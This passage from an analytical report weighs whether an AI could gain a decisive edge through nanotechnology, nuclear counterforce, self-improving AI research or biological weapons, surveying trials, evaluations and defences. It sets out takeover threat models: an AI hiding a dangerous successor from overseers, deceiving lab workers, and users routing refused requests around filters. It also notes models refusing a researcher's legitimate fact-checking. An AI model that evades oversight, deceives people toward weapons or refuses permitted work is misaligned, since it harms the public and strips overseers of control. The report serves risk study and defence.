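The best-known example of an unforeseen weapon comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who played the AI in the escape games described earlier. He imagined a superintelligent AI designing tiny machines called "diamondoid bacteria". They would copy themselves using sunlight and chemical elements from the air, ride high winds around the world, hide in people's blood and kill everyone at the same moment. He thinks people should assume a superintelligence could do at least this much, though it might think of something better. He argues that chemistry allows much stronger materials than those in living cells, so machines made from them could tear cells apart.

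If an AI could build such machines in secret, they would get past nearly every layer of defence at once, and nobody would have time to respond. Molecular engineering would then be the kind of domain the single domain theorem describes.

*"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023), by a computational physicist, reviews how far human scientists had got with Eric Drexler's 1991 proposal that machines could one day assemble materials molecule by molecule. In the early 2000s, a group called the Nanofactory Collaboration set out to do this with diamond, which is very stiff. It expected to have tools assembling structures in large numbers by 2023 and commercial self-replicating factories by 2030. It never managed to place even a few carbon atoms on a diamond surface.

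One of the group's papers simulated a tool that places a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. At that scale, the tool has to form a chemical bond with its cargo to carry it, then break the bond to release it. In the simulation, the tool usually pulled the carbon away again. A germanium tip failed four times out of five, and a silicon tip failed every time. In a later simulation, the germanium tip succeeded every time, which titotal finds hard to believe. Two tools that touched could also fuse together, so a factory would have to keep its many tools apart.

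The only experimental team in the collaboration, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, struggled even to see the atoms on a diamond surface. After ten months it had a few blurred images, and it switched to silicon, with more success. Moriarty told titotal that nobody had yet used such tools to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. titotal guessed that, at the pace of research in 2023, Drexler's factories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all.

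*grey goo is unlikely* also objects on chemical grounds that controlling atoms during a reaction takes a large, complicated arrangement of other atoms, "something very much like an enzyme". Living cells already use enzymes, so machines that needed them might resemble living cells more than a diamond factory.

Yudkowsky replied to titotal that he now mostly speaks of "covalently bonded" bacteria, because the word "diamondoid" makes people focus on the difficulties of diamond. Not relying on diamond avoids the objection from Moriarty's experiments but may give up some of the advantage. Another commenter pointed out that stiffness was supposed to let the machines work with atomic precision. Without it, parts drift, steps succeed only some of the time, and the machine needs ways to repair itself, as a cell does.

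### A million superintelligences and one laboratory

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose study of the conquistadors the previous section covers, thought titotal should have asked whether a million superintelligences could build such a factory within a few years. He considered the failure of a small human project weak evidence about that. People in the nineteenth century could have predicted aeroplanes without being able to design one.

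Kokotajlo and titotal were both at least 95% confident that some self-copying machine more impressive than ordinary microbes is physically possible, although titotal had no idea how much more impressive. Kokotajlo thought diamond had about an 80% chance of being workable in principle, while titotal put the chance at 10% or less. Kokotajlo gave his hypothetical million superintelligences a roughly even chance of building something like a nanofactory, but only about a 5% chance of building it from diamond. He called these wild guesses.

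The more important disagreement is about experiments. According to titotal, an AI working in secret would either have to rely on people in laboratories, which would limit it to human speed, or use an automated laboratory, which people would also have to build. Kokotajlo replied that he wasn't assuming secrecy, and that superintelligences with "an obedient human nation of servants" could probably build that laboratory in a year or two. In response, titotal argued that somebody in that nation would surely warn the rest of the world unless the AIs could control minds, in which case they would hardly need nanotechnology.

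That answer identifies the flaw in using the scenario to argue that scientific skill alone would be enough. An AI that commands a nation has already completed much of a takeover, presumably by persuasion, force or bargaining. Molecular machines might let it finish. An AI that was superb only at chemistry would start without a nation and would need strangers to run its experiments, and they might ask what the experiments were for.

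### Could AI make a nuclear arsenal useless?

An attacker could also gain a decisive advantage by using science to defeat a weapon that protects its opponents. Nuclear weapons limit what even a much stronger country can do. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States can't force Russia to give up anything its leaders would risk nuclear war to keep.

This protection depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one. In a November 2025 interview, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed with Luisa Rodriguez how AI might remove it. AI could help an attacker find and destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defences good enough to stop any missiles that survived the attack.

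Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They can stay underwater for months in an ocean of tens of millions of square miles, and seawater blocks radar. Listening for them is the main alternative, but modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. AI could help by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors and directing underwater drones. But the country that owns the submarines could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker.

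Missile launchers that travel by road look easier to find. Armies have filmed them from satellites and shown them off in parades, so there are plenty of images to train an AI on, and AI could greatly shrink the area an attacker has to search. But here too defenders can take cheap countermeasures, such as draping netting over roads, building decoys, or making the launchers drive faster.

An attacker would also need almost every strike to succeed. The table is for a hypothetical country with 10 submarines and 100 mobile launchers, where the chance of destroying each one doesn't depend on whether the others are destroyed.

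| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all 10 submarines | Chance of destroying all 110 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | less than 0.001% |
| 99% | 90% | 33% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

One surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so only one of the defender's weapons needs to survive an attack. This reverses the attacker's usual advantage of needing to find only one weak point.

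Attacking the command networks avoids this problem, because one failure could prevent every weapon from being launched. Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider it perhaps the most plausible approach. A bunker 700 metres underground may be safe from missiles, but its links to the weapons can still fail. Countries can prepare for this too. British prime ministers write letters telling submarine commanders what to do if the government no longer exists, so a submarine that lost contact might still launch its missiles.

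Nobody can rehearse any of these attacks against the real target. A president would have to launch hundreds or thousands of warheads based on an AI's confident assessment that it had not mistaken any decoy for a real target. Winter-Levy points out that the United States had nuclear weapons for several years before the Soviet Union did and didn't use that advantage to attack it.

These reasons for doubt are strongest if both sides have time to adapt. New sensor networks and missile defences would be visible, so rivals could respond while an attacker was still building them. But a sudden improvement in software that analyses existing intelligence might go unnoticed. Winter-Levy thinks AI could open dangerous periods of vulnerability if it improved faster than armed forces could change their habits, although the physics of the ocean would stay the same and the attacker's own military would also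 need time to use the new technology.

All this concerns a country using AI to dominate another. An AI acting for itself has no missiles for a first strike, so its ability to find submarines would be useful only if it controlled a nuclear state or had something to offer one. Political restraint might not deter an AI that controlled a nuclear state, but the risk of retaliation would. As long as the AI depended on power stations and chip factories, a single surviving submarine could do it enormous harm.

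### From calculations to weapons

AI has made its most impressive discoveries where it needs only a computer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. Some of the people who gave the agents these problems had no formal mathematical expertise.

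Chandra and colleagues tested agents on 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and a physicist from a neighbouring field much longer. GPT-6 Astra answered 98% correctly at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. It scored 92% without the internet, which suggests it had learned much of the literature in training. The weaker DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose weights anyone can download, scored 54% with the internet and 50% without.

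The problems require applying known methods to new cases. One is to take a published calculation about a black hole in five dimensions and derive the same result in four. AI agents had not made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by October, and Chandra and colleagues suggest this is because calculation comes late in research. Somebody first has to propose a theory, choose a question about it, and turn that question into something a person or machine can calculate.

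AI does much worse when it has to manage all of this itself. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, in 26 configurations, on 56 projects that 42 physicists had drawn from their own research. The agents received the kind of brief a supervisor might give a new student, then had to read the literature, choose a method, do the work and write a paper. An attempt passed only if its numerical results were right and the paper met every requirement that the original researcher considered essential. The best configuration passed 46 of its 168 attempts, or 27%.

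The agents mostly had the knowledge they needed and carried out their plans competently. They failed because their reasoning wasn't rigorous enough and they lacked an expert's intuition. Their 27% pass rate is still remarkable, since the physicists spent an average of about 270 days on the original projects.

Neither test required an agent to handle equipment, but a new weapon needs experiments, materials and usually factories. The United States spent about $2 billion on the atomic bomb during the Second World War. More than 80% of that paid for the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced enriched uranium and plutonium. Only about 4% paid for the Los Alamos laboratory, where physicists designed the bomb. Better designers could have saved little of the money, though a much better way to enrich uranium might have saved a lot.

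Practical work also limits how much time an AI could save. Suppose a weapon takes ten years to develop, four for thinking and calculation and six for experiments and construction. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would still need six years. To finish in one year, it would also have to do the practical work six times as fast. Running experiments at the same time helps only if they don't depend on each other. If each of 100 experiments takes a week and needs the result of the one before, the series lasts almost two years however many laboratories the AI can use.

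A better scientist may need fewer experiments, because it chooses more informative ones and learns more from each. It can also simulate some experiments, though titotal doubts that simulation could replace them altogether. The equations of quantum mechanics are too hard to solve exactly for most materials, and good approximations can take a supercomputer days or weeks. Codreanu and colleagues found in September 2026 that as AI makes some stages of science easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

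An AI might get round some of these limits by working openly. Companies would gladly test and manufacture a better battery or a cheaper chip, whoever designed it, and they might not notice that the equipment could also do something harmful. That would give the AI materials and factories without theft or fraud, but customers, regulators and rival companies would have years to examine the product, often with their own AI. Biological weapons are the main exception to much of this, because they need less equipment than other weapons of mass destruction.

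### An AI that excels at building AI

AI research probably has the weakest experimental bottleneck of any branch of science. Its experiments run on computers and need no uranium or test range, and an AI inside a leading developer already has access to some of the largest computers in the world.

AI research is also the branch of science that could supply every other skill. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes a system's direct reach, which is what it can do now, from its indirect reach, which is what it could do if it first built whatever would help. An AI that is brilliant at machine learning but hopeless with people can't persuade a general to do anything, but it might build an AI that could, or train itself to do it. Many readers of the book therefore consider intelligence amplification the most important of Bostrom's six skills. Others reply that an AI could reach the same point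 by starting with a different skill, for example by persuading human researchers to improve it or earning enough money to hire them.

An AI's indirect reach includes any skill it could eventually gain, however long that takes. Bostrom remarks that humanity's own indirect reach includes superintelligence, provided that people can eventually build one. If an AI needed 30 years to gain the skills it lacked, human defenders would have 30 years to respond. The argument for putting scientific skill first therefore depends on how quickly an AI could use it to gain the others.

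### What METR measured at Anthropic

The best public evidence about speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

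The main measurement comes from an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that either the index had understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models or the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

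METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train a model) was not the cause. But it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Researchers at Anthropic told METR they had seen "signs of life" that this might soon change.

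Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of progress in algorithms, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. Before METR had reached any conclusion, the company also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

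The redactions matter most for predicting what happens next. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks. METR's conclusion still deserves some weight, because METR had reasons to criticise Anthropic if it thought the redactions misleading, and it could disclose when its findings depended on them. But the conclusion covers only one year at one company and rests mostly on tasks with clear answers.

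### Do compute and data limit self-improvement?

Researchers need computing power to test new ideas, so if AI speeds up the researchers but not the computers, untested ideas will pile up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how large this effect could be. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

A model's overall capability depends on how much compute goes into training it and on how efficiently the software uses that compute. If efficiency used to provide two-thirds of the growth and compute grows no faster than before, efficiency has to improve 2.5 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. She then assumes a simple formula in which labour and the compute available for experiments matter equally:

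rate of software progress = constant × √(labour × experiment compute)

If the compute for experiments stays the same, doubling the rate of research progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra thinks the present gain in labour may be about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

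Cotra presents this as alarming because it implies that AI is already speeding up researchers enormously. But on her assumptions, ten times the labour produces only twice the overall progress, because researchers still have to wait for experiments, problems get harder and training compute grows no faster than before.

Anthropic may also have given its researchers more compute for experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that it had a strong incentive to, since faster researchers can make use of more experiments. In the formula he uses, software progress is proportional to labour to the power of 0.55 times experiment compute to the power of 0.45. A 2.5-fold acceleration then requires about 5.3 times the labour if compute stays the same, but only 2.5 times if compute grows by the same factor. Tadepalli calculates that such a scale-up would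 bring AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't contradict him, because experiments are a separate use of compute. If he is right, an AI would need a growing supply of chips, which people control, to keep accelerating software progress.

How far extra labour can replace compute is uncertain. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this from data on four leading laboratories between 2014 and 2024. One of their models implied that labour can replace compute fairly easily, but the other, which accounted for experiments having to grow with the largest models, implied that it can't.

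*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. This depends on whether AI's research output grows faster than the amount of research needed for each further improvement. Suppose AI's research ability doubles in twelve months, after which the AI does twice as much research each month. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, it arrives in nine months, and the one after that in less than seven. If each doubling takes three times as much research as the last, the next two take 18 and 27 months, and the acceleration dies out. The paper also considers a third possibility, in which better AI earns money that pays for more chips and data, easing the shortages.

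Data may be the hardest shortage to overcome for the skills that matter here. An AI can't practise making a new material work in a factory, or staging a coup, millions of times. However fast it thinks, it has to collect that experience from people and laboratories working at their usual speed. Two researchers writing for METR (2026) list shortages of data, compute and experiments among the reasons an acceleration might fizzle out. But they don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

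### Is it still one capability?

Like the AI in Bostrom's takeover scenario, an AI that improved itself in this way would be exceptional at many things before it met serious resistance. Strictly speaking, then, AI research isn't a decisive capability as the previous sections have used the term. But defenders who let an AI become good at AI research would still end up facing an opponent with all those other skills.

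People defending against an AI that does AI research could act earlier than those defending against an ordinary hacker. The AI needs big data centres for months, and its developer can limit what it works on and which of its successors go into use. Training a successor is also risky for the AI. Human developers don't yet know how to give a model exactly the goals they want, and an AI that hasn't solved this problem either might create a rival. It could avoid this by first becoming very good at controlling models' goals, a skill its developers would also want.

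But the developer has to notice that something is wrong, and AI increasingly does the work that would reveal the problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that full self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control, and that securing and monitoring these systems would then matter much more. An AI that wrote the training code, designed the safety tests and summarised the results for its managers would have the skill to create a more dangerous successor and the access needed to hide it.

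### Would defenders improve just as fast?

Better AI research improves AI for everybody who gets the results. The developer could use each new model to look for flaws in software, monitor other models and design vaccines. If defenders received every improvement on the same day as a potential attacker did, faster progress alone would not put them further behind.

Defenders usually get better AI later than the attacker does, and a lead of the same length becomes more valuable as progress speeds up. The gap is widest if the attacker is a developer's newest model. The developer could use another copy of that model to defend against it, but the copy might share its aims, and any older model would be weaker.

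Some defences would also speed up less than others. An AI might design a mask or a vaccine in a day, but people would still have to test, make and deliver it. The need for experiments and factories also slows an attacker's new weapons, so it doesn't always favour one side. It hurts defenders most when the attack needs only software, or when the attacker has already built its weapon and the defenders have only just identified it.

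## How much does AI help someone make a biological weapon?

Biological weapons need relatively little equipment, but they are hard to make. Terrorists and lone attackers have often tried, but CNAS (2024), an American think tank, notes that they have had limited success because such weapons are complex to build and use. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and plenty of money, and tried several times in the early 1990s to spread disease in and around Tokyo, but as far as investigators know, those attempts killed nobody.

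### Six barriers before a release

To release a biological weapon, an attacker needs knowledge, hands-on skill, materials, money, secrecy and a motive. Nearly everyone lacks the motive, including nearly everyone with the right training.

A chatbot can supply knowledge directly. It can save money by doing work that would otherwise take a paid specialist, but it can't do physical laboratory work or sign for a delivery. It could help or hurt secrecy, because asking a chatbot avoids asking a colleague but may leave a record that the AI company can search. AI might also affect motive, since somebody who had dismissed the idea as hopeless could start to take it seriously.

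Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much AI improves a person's chance of completing a task compared with other available tools, such as a search engine. Uplift depends on which barrier is holding the person back. The numbers in the table are invented and cover only two barriers, knowledge and hands-on skill. In this example, the AI supplies all the missing knowledge but no skill.

| Person | Chance of having the knowledge | Chance of having the skill | Chance of both without AI | Chance of both with AI |
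|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 20% | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| Expert | 80% | 80% | 64% | 80% |

The AI makes the novice five times as likely to succeed, a gain of four percentage points, and the expert only 1.25 times as likely, a gain of 16 points. The smaller multiple for experts may therefore add more danger than the larger one for novices. There are far more novices than experts, so the total danger also depends on how many people in each group would try, which nobody knows.

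### What a test score leaves out

The most recent test results come from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, published on December 2, 2026. SecureBio, an independent evaluator, gave OpenAI's newest model several sets of difficult biology questions. The model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in laboratory work with viruses, compared with 21.6% for human experts.

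The experts' score looks low partly because of the format. To get a question right, a person has to pick every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues or AI. So the result doesn't mean the model is three times as good at virology as the experts.

SecureBio found no sharp improvement over earlier models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on this test, slightly higher on another, and lower on two more. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had already outscored 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties (METR, 2026). Before then, a poor score could reassure a developer that a model was not dangerous. Now that models score well, these tests are much less useful for deciding whether to release a model, because a good score doesn't prove that it is dangerous.

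*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review that draws on several hundred papers to examine how far test scores are from an estimate of real risk. The gap is large. A test gives the model a clear question written by an expert, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. A test also doesn't measure whether the person could carry out the advice, get the materials or avoid attention, or whether they would want to hurt anyone. To turn a score into an estimate of risk, someone would have to estimate all of these, as well as how well the defences would work.

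SecureBio's scores also leave out the questions that the model refused to answer, so they measure the model's knowledge more than what an ordinary user could get from it. OpenAI restricts access to that knowledge by training the model to refuse and by running a separate filter. With the filter off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only about 2% of one set of hazardous requests, although earlier models had refused them all. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request. The full safeguards blocked all of these requests in every version SecureBio tested.

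The layers worked as they should here. One layer covered a gap in the other, and an outside tester found the gap before the model went on sale. The case also shows that a safeguard can weaken from one model to the next without anyone intending it.

### From written plans to laboratory work

RAND published an early trial of uplift in January 2024. According to AI CERTs, teams of three spent up to 80 hours planning a biological attack in one of four imaginary scenarios. Some had only the internet, and others also had one of two AI models. Experts scored how workable the plans were on a nine-point scale, and the teams with AI did no better. In the same month, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and found small improvements that could have been due to chance. The models in both trials are now nearly three years out of date.

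Later planning trials found that AI helped more. Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) concludes that people with modest scientific backgrounds now write significantly stronger plans for acquiring a biological weapon when they have a leading AI model. Experts seem to benefit too. In a trial that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on a planning task with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. But even the best plans were not fully workable, and someone with a better plan would still have to do all the physical work.

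Laboratory trials are rarer because they cost more and take longer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory attempted a routine, harmless genetic engineering task, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. The results tended to favour AI, but ten people are too few to show a difference reliably. The researchers emphasised that an untrained person's main problem is often a lack of skill rather than knowledge.

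*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The trial gave 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone, using harmless materials, on five tasks that modelled parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half had only the internet, and the rest also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

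Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

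The participants' experience was consistent with these modest results. The models often gave wrong answers on the task that depended most on analysing DNA sequences, and novices struggled to get accurate help. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI lowered their estimate of how much it helped them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

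This result surprised the people who had tried to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues report forecasts that 27% of participants with AI and 12% of those without it would complete the core tasks. METR, one of whose researchers helped lead the trial, says several people lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat after seeing the results.

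They were right to do so, but not by much. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the separate tasks into one project, all of which would make success harder for a real attacker. But a determined attacker might practise for longer than eight weeks and learn to use AI better than these participants, 40% of whom never gave a model a picture of their work. The models also dated from mid-2025, so the trial doesn't show how much those of late 2026 would help.

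The same generation of models had a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken, although the experts had less time. About 90% of the participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The models often did better alone than with a novice's help, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

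The two trials suggest that by mid-2025 AI had greatly lowered the knowledge barrier for novices, but a lack of hands-on skill still stopped nearly all of them. Brent and McKelvey (2025) are more alarmed, arguing in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. They may be right about the guidance, but the laboratory trial shows how much can still go wrong when an inexperienced person tries to follow it. The trial is weak evidence about people who already have the skill.

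The largest gap in the evidence concerns experts, because published trials of them have mostly tested written plans. METR wants researchers to start designing studies of expert teams, but expects these studies to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is hard to define. The summer trial cost $1.9 million, but METR thinks finding people to organise such trials is a bigger obstacle than money.

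### Five cases at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which skilled scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Such work is "dual-use", meaning the same knowledge could help make a medicine or a weapon. Two cases involved experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, one involved a grant application for other virus research, and two involved toxins. Anthropic withheld the names of the researchers, institutions and countries.

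Anthropic says it banned the accounts it found, but its filters had stopped only some of the work:

- In one of the virus cases, the filter blocked every request for help with a grant application. The scientists were using a platform that evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator was back within days and began to send requests that Claude would refuse to other companies' models.
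- In the other, the filter kept the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models. Over several weeks these gave help that Anthropic considers mostly clerical.
- The grant application in the third case took Claude Opus 5 about an hour to draft, including the central hypothesis and the design of the experiments. The filter did not block it, because the stated aim was to make a virus weaker.
- The toxin research went ahead largely without interference. Anthropic had designed its filter to keep novices away from known weapons capable of a catastrophe, and this work was on new compounds that might also become medicines.

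Anthropic thinks these cases show that people doing dual-use research linked to hostile states routinely get round its controls. None of the cases shows that anybody was building a weapon. The people involved are working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they meant any harm or conclude that a biological attack made with Claude's help is close. A search of 30 days of activity connected with hostile states' institutions found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

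Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who read the findings before publication, gave a more alarming interpretation. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes him calling them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI. The published details don't show which interpretation is right. Even people working on a secret weapons programme may not know its purpose. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet programme with thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive science.

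The cases also don't measure uplift, because nobody knows how the same scientists would have done without Claude. They do show that experts want this help enough to hide their identity and location. The platform that redirected refused requests also shows a weakness in treating AI companies' filters as layers. An attacker needs only one company's model to help, so each additional company gives them another chance. If five companies each independently refused 95% of dangerous requests, at least one would help about 23% of the time. Downloadable models make this worse, because no company sees the requests.

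### Blocking some attackers and deterring others

RAND published a strategy in August 2026 for stopping AI-assisted biological attacks before a biological agent is released. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports that the strategy covers only events at least about ten times as large as the COVID-19 pandemic. If scale means deaths, and COVID-19 killed about 20 million people, the smallest event covered would kill about 200 million, or 2.5% of the world's population. That would be a global catastrophe, but nearly everyone would survive.

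RAND sorted possible attackers into six profiles, from an individual or small group with few resources to a state whose AI and biology capabilities are close to America's. Some attackers are hard to deter but fairly easy to block. For example, a group that kills for its beliefs may not care about punishment, but it can fail for lack of information or materials. Governments are harder to block because they have their own laboratories and scientists, but the threat of retaliation can deter them. CNAS also points out that biological weapons are unwieldy and imprecise, so states are unlikely to use them on a large scale in the near term.

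*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes a strategy with nine measures of four kinds: controlling dangerous information, restricting materials, detecting signs of misuse and deterring attackers. RAND counts preparation for outbreaks as deterrence, because an attack that is likely to fail is less tempting. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to American biosecurity.

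Information is the hardest thing to control, because biologists have traditionally shared it. Steph Guerra, who led the RAND work, told Owens that most of the dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed. She said that open data and tools from universities worried her more than drug companies' private data, and she suggests giving only verified scientists access to the data most easily misused. But restricting a tool may not help much if its makers have published how it works. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra could rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, sometimes with better results than the originals.

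Tighter controls also hinder legitimate work. Turner used AI agents to check the facts in his review of biosecurity research, and nearly every model he tried refused at some point. He finished the fact-check by rereading the review himself.

Someone who already has the information still needs materials, which gives defenders a second chance to stop them. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) matches safeguards to each stage of making a biological threat, including checks before a company makes DNA to order. These companies can compare an order with a list of known dangerous sequences. A layered defence needs safeguards that fail for different reasons, and a chatbot's filter and a DNA company's check should usually do so.

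CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that screening against fixed lists won't be enough once novel organisms are fairly easy to design. CSIS thought this was well beyond the AI of the time, but perhaps closer than it seemed. According to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), a Stanford team reported in August 2026 that it had used AI to design a synthetic virus not found in nature. Designing a new virus is much easier than designing one that would cause a pandemic, but the result suggests that screening has to consider what a sequence might do as well as whether it is on a list. Researchers have already found one gap in the screening tools and helped to patch it.

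Detection could improve if organisations shared what they saw. An AI company might notice an odd series of questions and a DNA supplier an odd order, and each might dismiss it as noise. RAND wants them and government agencies to pool such signs. If three organisations each had an independent 30% chance of noticing something suspicious about an attacker, the chance that at least one would notice would be about 66%. But they would also see many harmless oddities, and comparing their records helps investigators decide which to pursue.

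Time is a serious problem for the whole strategy. RAND expects the hardest measures to take more than four years to build, and attackers would have much better AI by then. Several of the measures would also work less well if the United States acted alone. Bettelheim and Owens describe a survey of more than 100 national security experts in which 70% thought that AI already meaningfully raised the risk of biological weapons or would within two to three years.

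### An attacker without hands

RAND's profiles describe people and governments, and an AI acting for itself would not fit any of them well. It could have the knowledge of a state programme and perhaps stolen money, but it could do less physical work itself than even the weakest lone attacker. Controls on information would do little against an AI that already knew what it needed. Deterrence would also be uncertain because, as Shulman argues, an AI with many copies may not fear losing any of them. Defence would therefore depend on controlling materials and detecting suspicious activity. Both could work well, because the AI would need a supplier, a laboratory or a worker for every physical step, and any of them might ask questions.

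Novices would be the easiest people to hire, and the trial in Massachusetts is the closest evidence of how they would perform. Very few completed the core tasks, even with the AI's safeguards off and a laboratory equipped for them. But those novices decided for themselves when to consult the AI and whether to believe it. An AI in charge could give the instructions and check each result. Zhang and colleagues found that models often did better alone, which suggests that this would avoid some mistakes, though it would not give untrained workers the manual skill they lack.

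Experts have the skill, but they are much more likely to realise what they are making. Biopreparat misled large numbers of trained scientists about the purpose of their work, but the Soviet state owned the laboratories, paid the staff and punished people who talked. An AI would have to deceive strangers who work for other employers and could take their doubts to a colleague, a safety officer or the police.

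Robots may eventually remove this obstacle. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to AI connected to tools that automate laboratory work. For now, people own and supply automated laboratories and choose their customers, so they can check what a customer wants to make. This check would be weaker if they left it to an AI system, particularly one built on the same model as the attacker.

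If an AI worked with a government, or controlled one, it would have the laboratories, staff and official secrecy of the most capable attackers RAND describes. Threats might still deter that government's leaders, but only if they knew what their scientists were doing. The AI might not have to start a programme. Anthropic's cases show that state-supported laboratories already consult AI about dual-use research, which gives a model some influence over experiments that trained people with materials and permission will carry out.

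## Could an engineered pathogen defeat the defences that remain after release?

Once an attacker has got past every barrier to making a dangerous pathogen and released it, the people it infects spread it to others. The attacker doesn't have to reach every city, as an army would. If infections doubled every five days, one infection could in theory become eight billion in about five and a half months (33 doublings). Real epidemics slow down well before that, as people become immune or take precautions. Still, a small act can have worldwide effects, which is why biology is the favourite example of a decisive capability.

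An attacker who releases a pathogen gives up control of it, because nobody can recall it or reliably choose whom it reaches. Defenders still have several layers of protection. They can detect the outbreak early, keep people from infecting each other, and treat or vaccinate them.

### Who has the advantage?

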